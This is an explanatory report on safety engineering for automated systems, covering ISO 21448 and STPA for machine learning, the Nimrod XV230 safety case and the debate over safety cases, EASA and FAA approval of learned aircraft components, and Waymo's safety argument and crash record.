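The car industry's standard for these hazards is ISO 21448 (2022), *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*. It covers harm that can occur without any fault, because the specification was incomplete or the technology was not good enough for the situation. The standard's term for this is "functional insufficiency". It also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops watching the road because the car steers itself well. A separate standard, ISO 26262, covers faults in a car's electrical and electronic systems, such as a broken sensor or a programming error.

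Suppose a car brakes automatically when its camera detects a pedestrian. The camera works as designed, but glare from low sun on a wet road hides the pedestrian, so the car does not brake. The camera's limited ability to cope with glare is the functional insufficiency, and the standard calls the glare a triggering condition.

ISO 21448 divides driving scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous:

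| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | A pedestrian crosses in daylight and the car brakes | Low sun hides a pedestrian, and engineers have seen this in tests |
| **Unknown** | An unfamiliar road sign that the car handles correctly | A pedestrian carries a large mirror, the car does not detect them, and nobody has thought of this |

Engineers try to make both hazardous areas small enough that the remaining risk is acceptable. They reduce the known area by improving the camera, adding radar or preventing the system from operating in low sun, and then test whether the change works. To reduce the unknown area, they have to discover new scenarios through analysis, simulation and driving on real roads. STPA is one way to search for these scenarios before the car is built.

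Road testing finds common scenarios quickly but is much less effective when the danger comes from many rare ones. Suppose there are 1,000 unknown hazardous scenarios, each of which occurs once in 10 million kilometres. A car would meet one about every 10,000 kilometres. A million kilometres of test driving would reveal about 95 of them. Even if engineers fixed all 95, cars would still meet an unknown hazardous scenario about every 11,000 kilometres. A manufacturer also cannot directly measure the danger from scenarios it has not found, so it has to argue indirectly that this danger is small, for example from how rarely recent testing has revealed anything new.

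### STPA for systems that learn

Machine learning makes functional insufficiency harder to deal with because nobody writes the rule a trained system uses to recognise a pedestrian. In STPA's terms, the car's process model comes partly from training data, and an engineer cannot read the model to see what is missing. The first three steps of STPA still work. "The car does not brake when a pedestrian is in its path" is an unsafe control action whether a programmer or a training process produced the behaviour. The fourth step is harder, because analysts have to explain why the car might not brake.

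*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 31 papers that had applied or adapted STPA to such systems, and found that existing versions paid too little attention to how developers build the learned part. So it extended the control structure to cover data collection, training and testing, and tried this on an automatic emergency brake. In the glare example, this approach would lead analysts to ask who decides which weather conditions the training data must include, and how that person would learn that low sun was missing.

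In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) applied STPA and failure modes and effects analysis to text-to-image systems. They examined how developers prepare the data, combine the image generator with other models and offer the product to users. With both methods, they found social and ethical hazards as well as technical ones, many of them in the interactions between models, users and development teams. The study is evidence that analysts can find hazards around a model without understanding how it works inside. It did not measure how often those hazards cause harm.

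Touzet and colleagues adapt STPA and other classical methods to advanced AI, and they want analysts to build scenarios to which they can later add likelihoods. For the emergency brake, analysts would estimate how often low sun and a pedestrian occur together, and how often the camera then fails to detect the person. Engineers can measure both on the road. For an image generator, analysts would first have to find out how people use it, because millions of people use it in ways its developers did not foresee.

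## Do safety cases make systems safer?

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The Nimrod's safety case, finished by 2005, listed the hazard that probably destroyed XV230.

### What the Nimrod safety case got wrong

Fuel most likely overflowed during refuelling, ran back along the fuselage and seeped into a bay that contained a duct at about 400 degrees. Manufacturers had created this danger in stages by fitting the original duct in about 1969, an extension in about 1979 and permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)* considers it at least as likely as not that nothing on the aircraft failed, so a search for broken parts could have missed the problem. Zonal safety analysis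 is meant to find this kind of hazard by examining what is installed close together.

Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer, led the independent inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Several statements in the safety case did not match the aircraft:

| In the safety case | On the aircraft |
|---|---|
| A system detects and suppresses fires in the bay | The bay had no such system |
| The duct is in use only while the engines start | It was routinely in use throughout the flight |
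| Insulation keeps the duct's surface cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, and some of it was in poor condition |
| A fuel coupling leaks about once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked about 30 times a year in 1988, and once a fortnight by 2006 |

Three organisations could have caught these errors. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did most of the analysis and left 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and 30 per cent "unclassified". The duct fire, hazard H73, was both. According to the Review's executive summary, BAE deliberately did not disclose the scale of this unfinished work at handover meetings in 2004. The Ministry of Defence team that had ordered the safety case did not read BAE's reports carefully. It later dealt with the open hazards itself and labelled H73 "Tolerable". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the work without reading any of the reports.

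The people who flew and maintained the Nimrod might have noticed the mistakes, but few of them knew that the safety case existed. It was fully accessible from only one computer terminal, at a BAE site.

Everyone involved also assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown for 30 years. That record was weaker evidence than it seemed, because the permanent refuelling equipment was only about half that old, the RAF had been using the aircraft more heavily since the late 1990s, and the aircraft were ageing.

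Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have found the danger and prevented the accident. But the dangerous design was decades older than the safety case, and without one the RAF would presumably have gone on flying the Nimrod. The accident shows that a bad safety case can be a missed chance to find a hazard and can falsely reassure people, but it isn't evidence that the Nimrod would have been safer without one.

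### The proposal for "risk cases"

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep the method but change how the MOD used it. He recommended one concise "risk case" for each type of aircraft, kept up to date throughout the aircraft's life and backed by a single register of risks. The armed forces and their regulator would write it instead of paying industry to do so, and front-line crews and mechanics would have a major role. He intended the new name to remind everyone that the purpose was to manage risk, not to assume safety. He proposed defining a risk case as "reasonable confirmation that risks are managed to ALARP" (as low as reasonably practicable).

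The MOD accepted 80 of Haddon-Cave's 84 recommendations, according to his statement of December 2009, but rejected his new name for safety cases because it thought the change would cause confusion. It also changed some of the proposals it accepted. The Military Aviation Authority (MAA) External Audit Panel's *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations* records that the commanders responsible for operating an aircraft, rather than the regulator, would own its safety case, and that industry would still supply the initial case for the design. The MOD accepted his new definition of a safety case for aircraft in 2009, but the MAA's manual still defines one as an argument that a system "is safe".

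Writing new rules proved easier than changing practice. In 2012 the audit panel found regulations in place but did not examine in detail whether safety cases had become shorter. In *Implementation of improved Air System Safety Case Regulation* (2019), the Military Aviation Authority reported that its recent audits had found the development and use of safety cases "poorly defined and understood", especially for new aircraft.

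### The objections

Nancy Leveson, the engineer behind STPA, criticized safety cases in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She defined a safety case narrowly, as an argument for why a system is safe. Someone who has to argue for that conclusion tends to look for evidence that supports it and overlook evidence against it. Even honest, competent engineers are prone to this confirmation bias. Hobbs writes in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (2015) that researchers have shown this bias to be extremely difficult, or even impossible, to keep out of a safety case.

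The bias matters more if the safety argument is written after the design is finished. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists this "after-the-fact assurance" among Leveson's other objections. By then, admitting a serious flaw may mean an expensive redesign, so the author has a strong reason to explain the flaw away. Tim Kelly, who developed the six-step method for building safety cases, called the result an "apologetic safety case", in which the system doesn't quite work as intended but there is always a reason why that is acceptable.

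Commercial interests add to the pressure, because the manufacturer wants the customer to accept the product and the customer often wants to start using it. In a 2017 speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave said that military safety cases tended to reach the conclusion the customer or designer wanted. He also said that consultants who had sometimes never seen the equipment wrote long documents to justify their invoices.

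Writing safety cases takes time away from work on the system itself. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe but do little to make it so.

A good reviewer could in principle correct all of this, but has to work from the evidence the author chose and needs to understand the system almost as well as the author does. In a 2014 mailing-list discussion, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, Leveson doubted that the United States could find enough regulators able to evaluate whatever argument they were given. There is some support for her concern from Britain, where a former railway inspector told the public inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove train crash that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

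### The replies

Peter Wilkinson helped regulate North Sea oil after the Piper Alpha disaster and later advised on setting up Australia's offshore regulator. In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, he agrees that confirmation bias is a problem, and says this is why Britain and Australia rely so heavily on a regulator to challenge each safety case. He thinks Leveson paid too little attention to the regulator's role and relied too much on the example of the Nimrod, whose safety case regime he considers seriously flawed. His answer is fair where the regulator has enough staff and can refuse permission. But the Nimrod also had an independent adviser, so appointing a reviewer is not enough.

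Feakins and colleagues would answer the objection that the argument comes too late by saying that a proper safety case starts with development. If an engineer finds that fuel can reach a hot duct while the aircraft is still being designed, the duct can be moved. This answers the objection for safety cases that do start then, but the Military Aviation Authority's rules have formally required this only since 2019.

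Other ways of approving a system also leave room for bias. Leveson (2014) argued that a required process avoids confirmation bias because engineers do not choose which information to give the regulator. The Boeing 737 MAX is a strong counterexample, because the required process still depended on Boeing's optimistic assumptions about how pilots would react. In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, another mailing-list contributor reports that some companies present the same case for the same equipment under both kinds of regime, and that he sees no systematic difference in how assessors approach them. He adds that prescriptive standards create their own biases, for example by setting weak requirements for software that a company says is "proven in use".

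### The offshore record

Supporters and critics of safety cases have both claimed that accident records support them. Zotov (2021), in *Moving From SMS to Safety Case*, writes that major accidents used to recur in the North Sea but stopped after operators had to produce safety cases. Leveson wrote in 2011 that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson objects that she gave no source and that published North Sea data do not support her claim. But the data he cites begin in the late 1990s, several years after the safety case rules took effect, so they don't allow a before-and-after comparison.

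Even a complete record might not settle the question, because disasters are rare. Suppose a region has one major disaster every 20 years on average. If a new law changes nothing, the chance of no disaster in the next 20 years is e^(−1), or 37 per cent. If the law halves the risk, the chance is e^(−0.5), or 61 per cent. Twenty years without a disaster would therefore be only weak evidence that the law worked. It would take about 60 years without one to rule out the old rate with 95 per cent confidence. Minor injuries are more common, but Wilkinson warns that they are a poor guide to the risk of explosions and other major accidents.

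The most detailed early evidence is HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995). Researchers at Aberdeen University interviewed managers at 21 companies, 16 that ran oil and gas platforms and five that owned drilling rigs. Most managers supported the idea of safety cases, and said the rules had made people more aware of risk and helped them spend safety money where it mattered. They also complained about bureaucracy; one company had to write separate cases for installations of the same design.

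Nine of the 21 companies said the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety. Ten others named Lord Cullen's report on Piper Alpha as the main influence. That report also led to the regulations, so the two effects are hard to separate. Other changes happened around the same time. Companies modified their platforms soon after the disaster, and a 1989 law required emergency valves on pipelines. Some large companies were also reorganising their management for business reasons, and one manager called the arrival of the safety case rules a "happy coincidence".

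HSE also reported evidence of a "substantial reduction in risk", but this came from risk figures in a limited number of the safety cases. These figures can show that companies planned useful improvements, but they aren't independent evidence that the platforms became safer, because they were estimates by companies that needed HSE's approval. HSE was also evaluating its own regulations, although it left the choice of companies and the interviews to the university. HSE put the industry's costs to the end of 1995 at £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion, near the bottom of its forecast range.

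### Reviews and missing experiments

Wilkinson quotes a 2003 literature review that the consultancy Vectra wrote for HSE on the "perceived" benefits and disadvantages of safety cases. It found good support for the view that safety cases help companies identify and control hazards better, sometimes because a company had never before thought about its operations so systematically. Views were mixed on whether they improved safety culture, and some companies questioned whether the benefits justified the cost.

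*Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) compared six British industries: cars, civil aviation, defence, nuclear power, petrochemicals and railways. Specialists reviewed the literature on each industry in early 2011, two other experts checked each review, and the results were discussed at a workshop. The study found that inexperienced companies and regulators could end up with complex, unfocused documents written mainly to satisfy the rules. In the car industry, many safety cases concentrated on the development process.

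The study covered only areas where safety cases already played an important role, so it could not compare them with other methods, and it did not measure their effect on accidents. Several of its authors, including Kelly, had helped develop the method, yet they called for research into whether it works and what it costs. For hospitals, they suggested using safety cases to set out risks rather than to show a regulator that safety is acceptable, which is close to what Haddon-Cave meant by a risk case. *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, also by researchers in the field, finds very little work evaluating whether safety cases are effective.

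Experiments could answer some of the narrower questions. In the 2014 mailing-list discussion, one contributor suggested testing which errors reviewers miss, whether an explicit argument helps them find weaknesses, and whether they find fewer if someone has led them to expect a safe system. No published experiment seems to answer these questions for safety cases. Hobbs ran an experiment on whether the choice of notation changes the structure of the arguments people write, but it does not show whether readers can find flaws in those arguments.

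Such an experiment need not be large. Researchers could plant one serious error in a safety case, such as a fire suppression system that does not exist, and give it to two groups of engineers, telling only one group that the aircraft had flown safely for 30 years. If 40 per cent of that group and 60 per cent of the other found the error, a study with about 95 engineers in each group would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Finding that many qualified reviewers would be difficult, but the experiment would be much quicker than waiting 60 years for accident data.

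### When a safety case is likely to help

The existing evidence suggests that safety cases help most when engineers start them early enough to change the design and the people who operate and maintain the system help write them. They also need a competent reviewer who checks the claims against the real machine and can stop its use. The evidence for these conditions comes mainly from accident inquiries and managers' opinions. The Nimrod's safety case met none of them, so the accident cannot show which one matters most.

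The best-supported benefit of writing a safety case is that it can make an organisation look for hazards it had not considered. Nobody has shown whether this leads to fewer accidents, or whether the same money would save more lives if spent on inspections, better equipment or another method of analysis. A regulator that requires safety cases is relying on a plausible account of how they help, with little direct evidence of how much they help.

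## How can a machine-learning component be approved for aircraft?

Development assurance, the usual route to approval for airliner software, relies on engineers tracing each requirement to the code. This tracing does not work for a component that learns its task from examples. Suppose an airliner has a forward-facing camera and a neural network that locates the runway in each picture during landing. The network calculates its output using thousands or millions of numbers called weights. Engineers collect pictures in which people have marked the runway, and a training program adjusts the weights until the network's answers match the marks, so engineers never write a rule for recognising a runway.

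### What stops working

Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, describe several gaps in the existing standards. Nobody can identify the weights that make the network ignore taxiways in the way an engineer can identify the line of code that carries out a requirement. Measuring how thoroughly tests exercise the code also stops being useful, because every picture passes through the whole network and a single test can achieve 100 per cent coverage. Engineers also train the network on powerful computers but run it on a small one in the aircraft, where slight differences could change its answers.

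In *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025), an engineer at the avionics maker Collins Aerospace explains that developers freeze a model before installing it, so the same input always gives the same output. But nobody can tell from the weights which inputs will make the model fail, so engineers depend heavily on an error rate measured in tests.

That rate holds only for pictures like those tested. Suppose the network misreads 1 picture in 10,000 in ordinary light but 1 in 100 when the sun is low and straight ahead. Tests without low sun would give an error rate of 1 in 10,000. If 2 per cent of real landings face a low sun, the true rate is

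(0.98 × 0.0001) + (0.02 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0003,

which is three times higher, and two-thirds of the errors occur in those few landings.

### Learning assurance in Europe

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has been working since 2020 on the evidence that developers of such components should provide. EASA (2026) sorts AI systems by how they share work with people. Level 0 covers systems that process information without any link to a decision. The other levels might apply to the landing camera like this:

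| Level | Role of the AI | Landing camera |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assists a person | Outlines the runway on the pilot's display |
| 2 | Acts or decides under human oversight | Steers the approach while the pilot supervises |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention | Lands an aircraft that has no pilot on board |

These levels are separate from software levels A to E, which depend on how severe a failure could be.

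Developers must also define an operational design domain, the conditions in which the component is designed to work. For the camera, this might be daylight, paved runways and visibility above five kilometres. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) explains that the domain guides the choice of data. If developers forget low sun when they define the domain, they will probably leave it out of both training and tests.

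Within that domain, EASA expects learning assurance, which is evidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the component will perform as required on new inputs. For the landing camera, the steps that Bezzecchi and colleagues describe might look like this:

1. Data management: the developers decide what the pictures must cover, check the marks and look for gaps, such as too few wet runways.
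2. Training: they record the data, settings and software behind each version, so that an investigator can trace the origin of a fault.
3. Verification: they measure performance on pictures that played no part in training.
4. Generalisation: they calculate a limit on how much worse the network could perform on new pictures.
5. Robustness: they check that small disturbances, such as rain on the lens, do not change the answer much.
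6. Installation: they show that the version on the aircraft's computer behaves like the one they trained.

EASA also asks for explainability. Engineers and investigators need to know why the network gave a wrong answer, and pilots need to know when to rely on it. A heat map can help by marking the parts of a picture that most influenced the answer. It might show that the network finds runways by the grass beside them, which would make it unreliable at a desert airport. Where developers cannot explain a model well enough, EASA expects additional safety measures.

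Human oversight needs its own evidence, because EASA does not consider it enough to place a person "in the loop". It suggests that regulators ask whether the person's expected role is realistic in abnormal conditions, a test that Boeing's assumptions about 737 MAX pilots would have failed.

At first, EASA will accept only components that learn from labelled examples before installation, and none at software level A or B. This excludes a landing system whose errors alone could cause a catastrophe, because it would need level A. Developers also cannot claim a lower level for a network just because it is a small part of a larger system.

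### How far the rules have got

Most of this comes from EASA's concept papers, which are non-binding guidance. EASA already applies them to individual projects through special conditions. It published its first formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. The proposal sets out how aviation would meet the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. It covers Levels 1 and 2 and systems that learn from labelled or unlabelled data. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, it defers generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error.

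The consultation lasted three months. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (Bailey) reports that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to write this general framework into the rules for each area of aviation. In September 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) described the agency as still moving towards such requirements.

The guidance is further along than the rules. In June 2026, EASA (2026) published proposed issue 3 of its concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which reasons from explicit rules or stored knowledge) and Level 3. The comment period closed on 12 August.

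In the United States, the FAA starts from individual projects, agreeing with the manufacturer on the evidence for each one in a document called an issue paper. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, released in August 2024, keeps existing rules except where they prove inadequate and recommends starting with lower-risk uses. The first approvals will go only to "learned" AI, which no longer changes, and not to "learning" AI, which adapts in service. The roadmap also calls for developers to treat AI as a computer rather than a person, because human-like descriptions obscure the designer's responsibility. In late September 2026, the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* listed no draft policies on any subject, including AI.

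Manufacturers want one standard that both regulators accept. SAE International and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, are writing it as ARP6983/ED-324. Their committee presentation, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), limits the first edition to frozen models trained on labelled data, at level C or below. A first vote drew about 1,800 comments. The committee was then aiming for June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026.

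The FAA worries that the draft concentrates on how developers build a model instead of on the finished product. It wants measurements of the installed model, such as its expected error and how much its output changes when the input changes slightly. The criticism is fair because even perfect records of data and training do not show that a network works. But tests of the finished network can also omit low sun if nobody thought of it, so regulators need both kinds of evidence.

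### What current methods can show

In a two-year project for EASA, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues tested methods that developers might use to meet the agency's objectives. They reported the results in *MLEAP* in May 2024. The three test tasks were transcribing air traffic controllers' speech, finding dents and lightning damage on aircraft, and imitating the lookup tables of ACAS Xu, the drone version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system.

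Results were mixed for generalisation bounds, which are calculated limits on the gap between a model's performance on known and new data. The bounds were precise enough to support confidence in the test results for moderately sized networks, but were inconclusive for deep networks, the usual kind for recognising images. They also rest on assumptions about the quality of the data, so a bound calculated from pictures without low sun would not cover landings facing a low sun.

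No method could directly measure whether a data set is complete or representative, because that would require knowing everything the system will encounter. The two aims also conflict, because adding pictures of rare conditions helps a network learn them but makes the data match ordinary flying less closely. Galibert and colleagues conclude that developers still need expert judgement to justify the balance they choose.

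Robustness proofs mostly cover only inputs close to a single example. Developers might prove that the network still finds the runway in one picture if every pixel becomes up to 2 per cent brighter or darker, but that proof would not apply to a picture of another airport. Statistical tests can sample many more conditions, but there are far too many possible pictures to test them all. Galibert and colleagues therefore recommend combining methods.

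They also warn that an accuracy figure does not show which kinds of damage the system gets wrong. Their accuracy target for the damage inspection was 95 per cent. If the other 5 per cent are shallow dents, the system may still be useful, but if they are mostly lightning strikes, it could be dangerous.

### One error in 10,000 pictures

EASA's 2024 guidance includes a visual landing system among its worked cases. The invented landing camera shows why the error rate for single pictures is not enough. Suppose the camera takes ten pictures a second during the last minute of an approach, 600 in all, and the network misreads 1 in 10,000. If the errors are random, about 6 per cent of landings would include at least one. If steering by a wrong answer would be catastrophic, the limit is about one in a billion per landing, so the network alone would exceed it by a factor of nearly 60 million.

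An engineer might reply that one wrong picture does no harm, because the autopilot responds only to three in a row. If errors were independent, the chance of three in a row during a landing would be about

600 × 0.0001 × 0.0001 × 0.0001 = 0.0000000006,

or 0.6 in a billion, which seems to meet the limit. But pictures taken a tenth of a second apart show almost the same scene. Suppose that after one misreading, the next picture has a 90 per cent chance of being wrong too. Errors then come in runs of ten pictures on average, so a run begins on only 1 picture in 100,000. Of these runs, 81 per cent last for at least three pictures, which gives

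600 × 0.00001 × 0.81 ≈ 0.005,

or about one landing in 200. This is 8 million times the previous answer, although the error rate per picture is the same.

Waiting for 30 wrong pictures instead of three would reduce the figure only to about one landing in 3,500, and would make the autopilot respond to correct information three seconds later. In the worst case, all the errors occur in one landing out of 10,000, perhaps because a freshly painted taxiway looks like a runway, and waiting does not help.

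The same correlation weakens the test evidence. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below 1 in 10,000, developers must test the component on about 30,000 independent pictures without it making an error. Fifty filmed landings contain 30,000 pictures, but pictures from the same landing are not independent, so the evidence is closer to that from 50 tests than from 30,000.

### A monitor and a simple backup

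Engineers can instead design the aircraft so that a misreading is not catastrophic by itself. Suppose a separate monitor compares the network's answer with a position from satellite navigation and a stored map of the runway. If they disagree, a conventional autopilot abandons the landing and climbs away. Better training and stricter operating conditions have cut serious misreadings to 1 landing in 100,000. The monitor misses 1 in 20,000 of these, and the climb fails once in 50,000 attempts. The chance of a catastrophe is then about

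0.00001 × (0.00005 + 0.00002) = 0.0000000007,

or 0.7 in a billion per landing, which is within the limit. The network's own error rate is 10,000 times the limit. Developers could support that rate with about 300,000 varied landings free of serious misreadings, most of them simulated, if the simulator is realistic.

This calculation holds only if the monitor fails independently of the network. If 1 per cent of serious misreadings come from an error in a runway map that both use, that shared cause alone gives 0.00001 × 0.01, or 100 in a billion. A second network trained on the same pictures would be a poor monitor because it would probably misread the same scenes.

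False alarms also add risk. If the monitor needlessly abandons 1 landing in 1,000, and the backup fails with probability 0.00002 when used, then false alarms lead to a backup failure in 0.001 × 0.00002, or 20 in a billion, of all landings. Unless the aircraft can safely return to the vision system, this risk exceeds the limit even if the network never makes a mistake.

In runtime assurance, a complex function runs in normal operation, and a simple, verified one takes over when a monitor detects that the system is leaving safe limits. This is attractive because engineers can check a small monitor and backup far more thoroughly than a large network. FAA (2024) slides list runtime assurance as a research topic, and Evans reports that the air-taxi developer Joby Aviation wants similar guardrails around its machine-learning functions.

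The monitor must recognise danger early enough for the backup to act. Suppose the aircraft has to stay within 20 metres of the runway's centreline, and a misreading makes it drift sideways at 3 metres per second. If the monitor needs one second to react and the backup then slows the drift by 1 m/s every second, the aircraft moves another

(3 × 1) + 3²/(2 × 1) = 7.5 metres.

The monitor must therefore act when the aircraft is 12.5 metres from the centreline. At a drift of 5 metres per second, it would have to act at 2.5 metres from the centreline, where ordinary gusts could set it off. At 6 metres per second, the aircraft needs 24 metres, so even a monitor that acted on the centreline would act too late.

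Some errors do not show in the aircraft's motion. If the network mistakes a parallel taxiway for the runway, the aircraft can make a stable approach to the wrong strip. A monitor that checks only speed, height and bank angle would not detect this. The monitor needs independent information about where the runway is, which satellite navigation may not always provide. Joby uses machine learning for three functions, one of which is navigation without GPS, where a check based on satellite navigation would be unavailable.

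### Approvals so far

The best-documented learned function to get through part of the approval process is a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude. Conventional software could already do this task, but with more computing power. The network's software level is D, and the pilot decides whether to follow its advice. Collins chose a low-risk function to test the certification process and worked with the FAA for over a year. The FAA then approved an issue paper that settles which evidence Collins can use to show compliance. This does not by itself approve the network for installation in an aircraft.

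The FAA's roadmap also classifies ACAS X as a product of machine learning, but the system's lookup tables are easier to check than a neural network because engineers can inspect each entry.

Warwick reported in *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* that the Swiss company Daedalean expected approval by early 2025 for a camera system that helps pilots of small aircraft spot other traffic. No approval seems to have been announced since. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA's first formal approvals by the end of 2025, but in September 2026 EASA still described AI assistance for flight crews as something the industry was exploring.

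## How is the safety of driverless cars argued and measured?

Driverless cars that depend on machine learning already carry paying passengers in American cities, while aviation regulators are still working out how to approve components that learn. The largest operator is Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, so outsiders can now check its safety argument against a substantial accident record.

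### UL 4600 and two companies' safety cases

The American standards organisation UL published the main standard for these arguments, UL 4600, in 2020. It requires a developer to write a safety case but does not prescribe a design, a particular test or a maximum crash rate. It lists many hazards and common mistakes, and the developer must deal with each one or explain why it does not apply. An independent assessor then reviews the case. The standard also calls for safety performance indicators, which measure whether a claim in the safety case still holds once the cars are in service.

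School buses make a good example. American drivers must stop for a bus that is flashing its red lights, because children may be crossing the road. A developer might build this part of its case in five steps:

1. Hazard analysis: engineers list what could go wrong, including cases where nothing has broken, which ISO 21448 covers. The car might not recognise the bus, or it might stop and then move off too early.
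2. Scenario tests: they stage encounters with a bus on a closed course, in different light and traffic.
3. Simulation: they run the software through thousands of variations on encounters that real cars have recorded.
4. Release criteria: they set limits in advance, and the company releases the software only if it meets them.
5. Monitoring: they count how often cars in service pass a stopped bus, and compare the figure with what the safety case assumed.

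The top claim in Waymo's safety case is that its system poses no unreasonable risk. Waymo sorts hazards by vehicle architecture, driving behaviour and operations, and checks every new software version against acceptance criteria. It judges how well the car avoids collisions by comparing it with a model of a sober driver who is already looking at the danger. This is a demanding comparison because real drivers are sometimes drunk or looking at a phone. According to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), the company monitors its cars after release to check whether they still meet the measures on which it based its approval.

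Aurora, which runs driverless trucks in Texas, has published a framework that divides its top claim differently, into five sub-claims: the vehicle drives proficiently, it stays safe when something fails, it keeps improving, it copes with misuse and unavoidable events, and the company is trustworthy. The fifth is unusual because it concerns the people who supply the evidence for the other four.

Both companies have published the outline of their argument but little of the evidence supporting it. Readers can see that Waymo has acceptance criteria, but they cannot judge whether its school bus tests were any good. Outsiders have to rely mainly on the crash record to check the companies' arguments.

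### The 275-million-mile calculation

Ten years ago, that check looked hopelessly slow. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to match human drivers. Americans were dying at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. At 95 per cent confidence, the formula for failure-free testing gives

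−ln(0.05) / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove driverless cars safe by test driving before putting them on sale. To show with 95 per cent confidence that their fatality rate was no higher than human drivers', the cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Showing that driverless cars were 20 per cent better than people would take about 11 billion miles.

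Waymo has now driven roughly the first distance, mostly as a commercial service. But the formula applies only if there are no deaths, regardless of fault, and in January 2025 a person died when a speeding driver in San Francisco hit vehicles waiting at a traffic light, including an empty Waymo car. Injuries are far more common than deaths, so they provide much more evidence about the safety of a fleet this size.

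### Crash rates so far

Waymo estimates how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas:

| Worst outcome of the crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

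The counts come from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals use a simple Poisson calculation that treats the human figures as exact, so they exclude uncertainty in the benchmark. In a peer-reviewed 2025 paper covering 56.7 million miles, Waymo's researchers had reported an 85 per cent reduction in serious-injury crashes, with a much wider interval.

The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers. In the preprint *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) examined about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. They counted 64 crashes that a reasonable person would, or might, have reported to the police. Waymo's rate was 1.28 such crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, a ratio of 0.32 (95 per cent interval 0.25 to 0.40). For crashes with non-fatal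 injuries, the ratio was 0.19 (0.11 to 0.32).

Waymo's improvement over human drivers varies by type of crash. In its data, 15 crashes between vehicles at intersections injured someone, whereas human drivers would have had 404 such crashes. For rear-end crashes the figures are 88 and 169. In most of these, another vehicle seems to have run into the Waymo. Teoh and colleagues found 13 crashes in which the Waymo was hit from behind and two in which it hit the car in front. Its rate of being hit from behind was 40 per cent below that of human drivers, but the interval for the ratio (0.35 to 1.03) just includes 1, which would mean no difference.

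More miles of driving make it easier to tell whether driverless cars reduce crashes with cyclists. Teoh and colleagues recorded only three such crashes, so their ratio of 1.19 had a wide plausible range, from 0.38 to 3.69. Waymo's larger record shows a clear reduction, with nine cyclist injury crashes against 65 expected, though it counts a slightly different outcome.

### Are there enough miles to judge deaths?

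Not yet. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes, but at the human rate they calculated, about 0.022 per million miles, only 1.1 would be expected in 50 million miles. Average human drivers would have had none about a third of the time. (This rate is higher than 1.09 per 100 million partly because it counts every vehicle involved in a fatal crash.)

At the same rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles. Waymo does not report deaths separately because, it says, it has driven too few miles to find a statistically significant difference. Its most severe category, which includes any fatal crashes, contains three crashes, so at most three were fatal. Human drivers who averaged six fatal crashes over that distance would have three or fewer about 15 per cent of the time, so the result is encouraging but could be due to chance.

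### Is the comparison fair?

Neither study measures safety on freeways, where Waymo had driven little or not at all. Road type may also affect the results for other streets. Nearly half of the Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted happened where the speed limit was 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8 per cent of crashes in the human-driven comparison group. The researchers had no mileage figures broken down by speed limit, so they could not correct for this difference.

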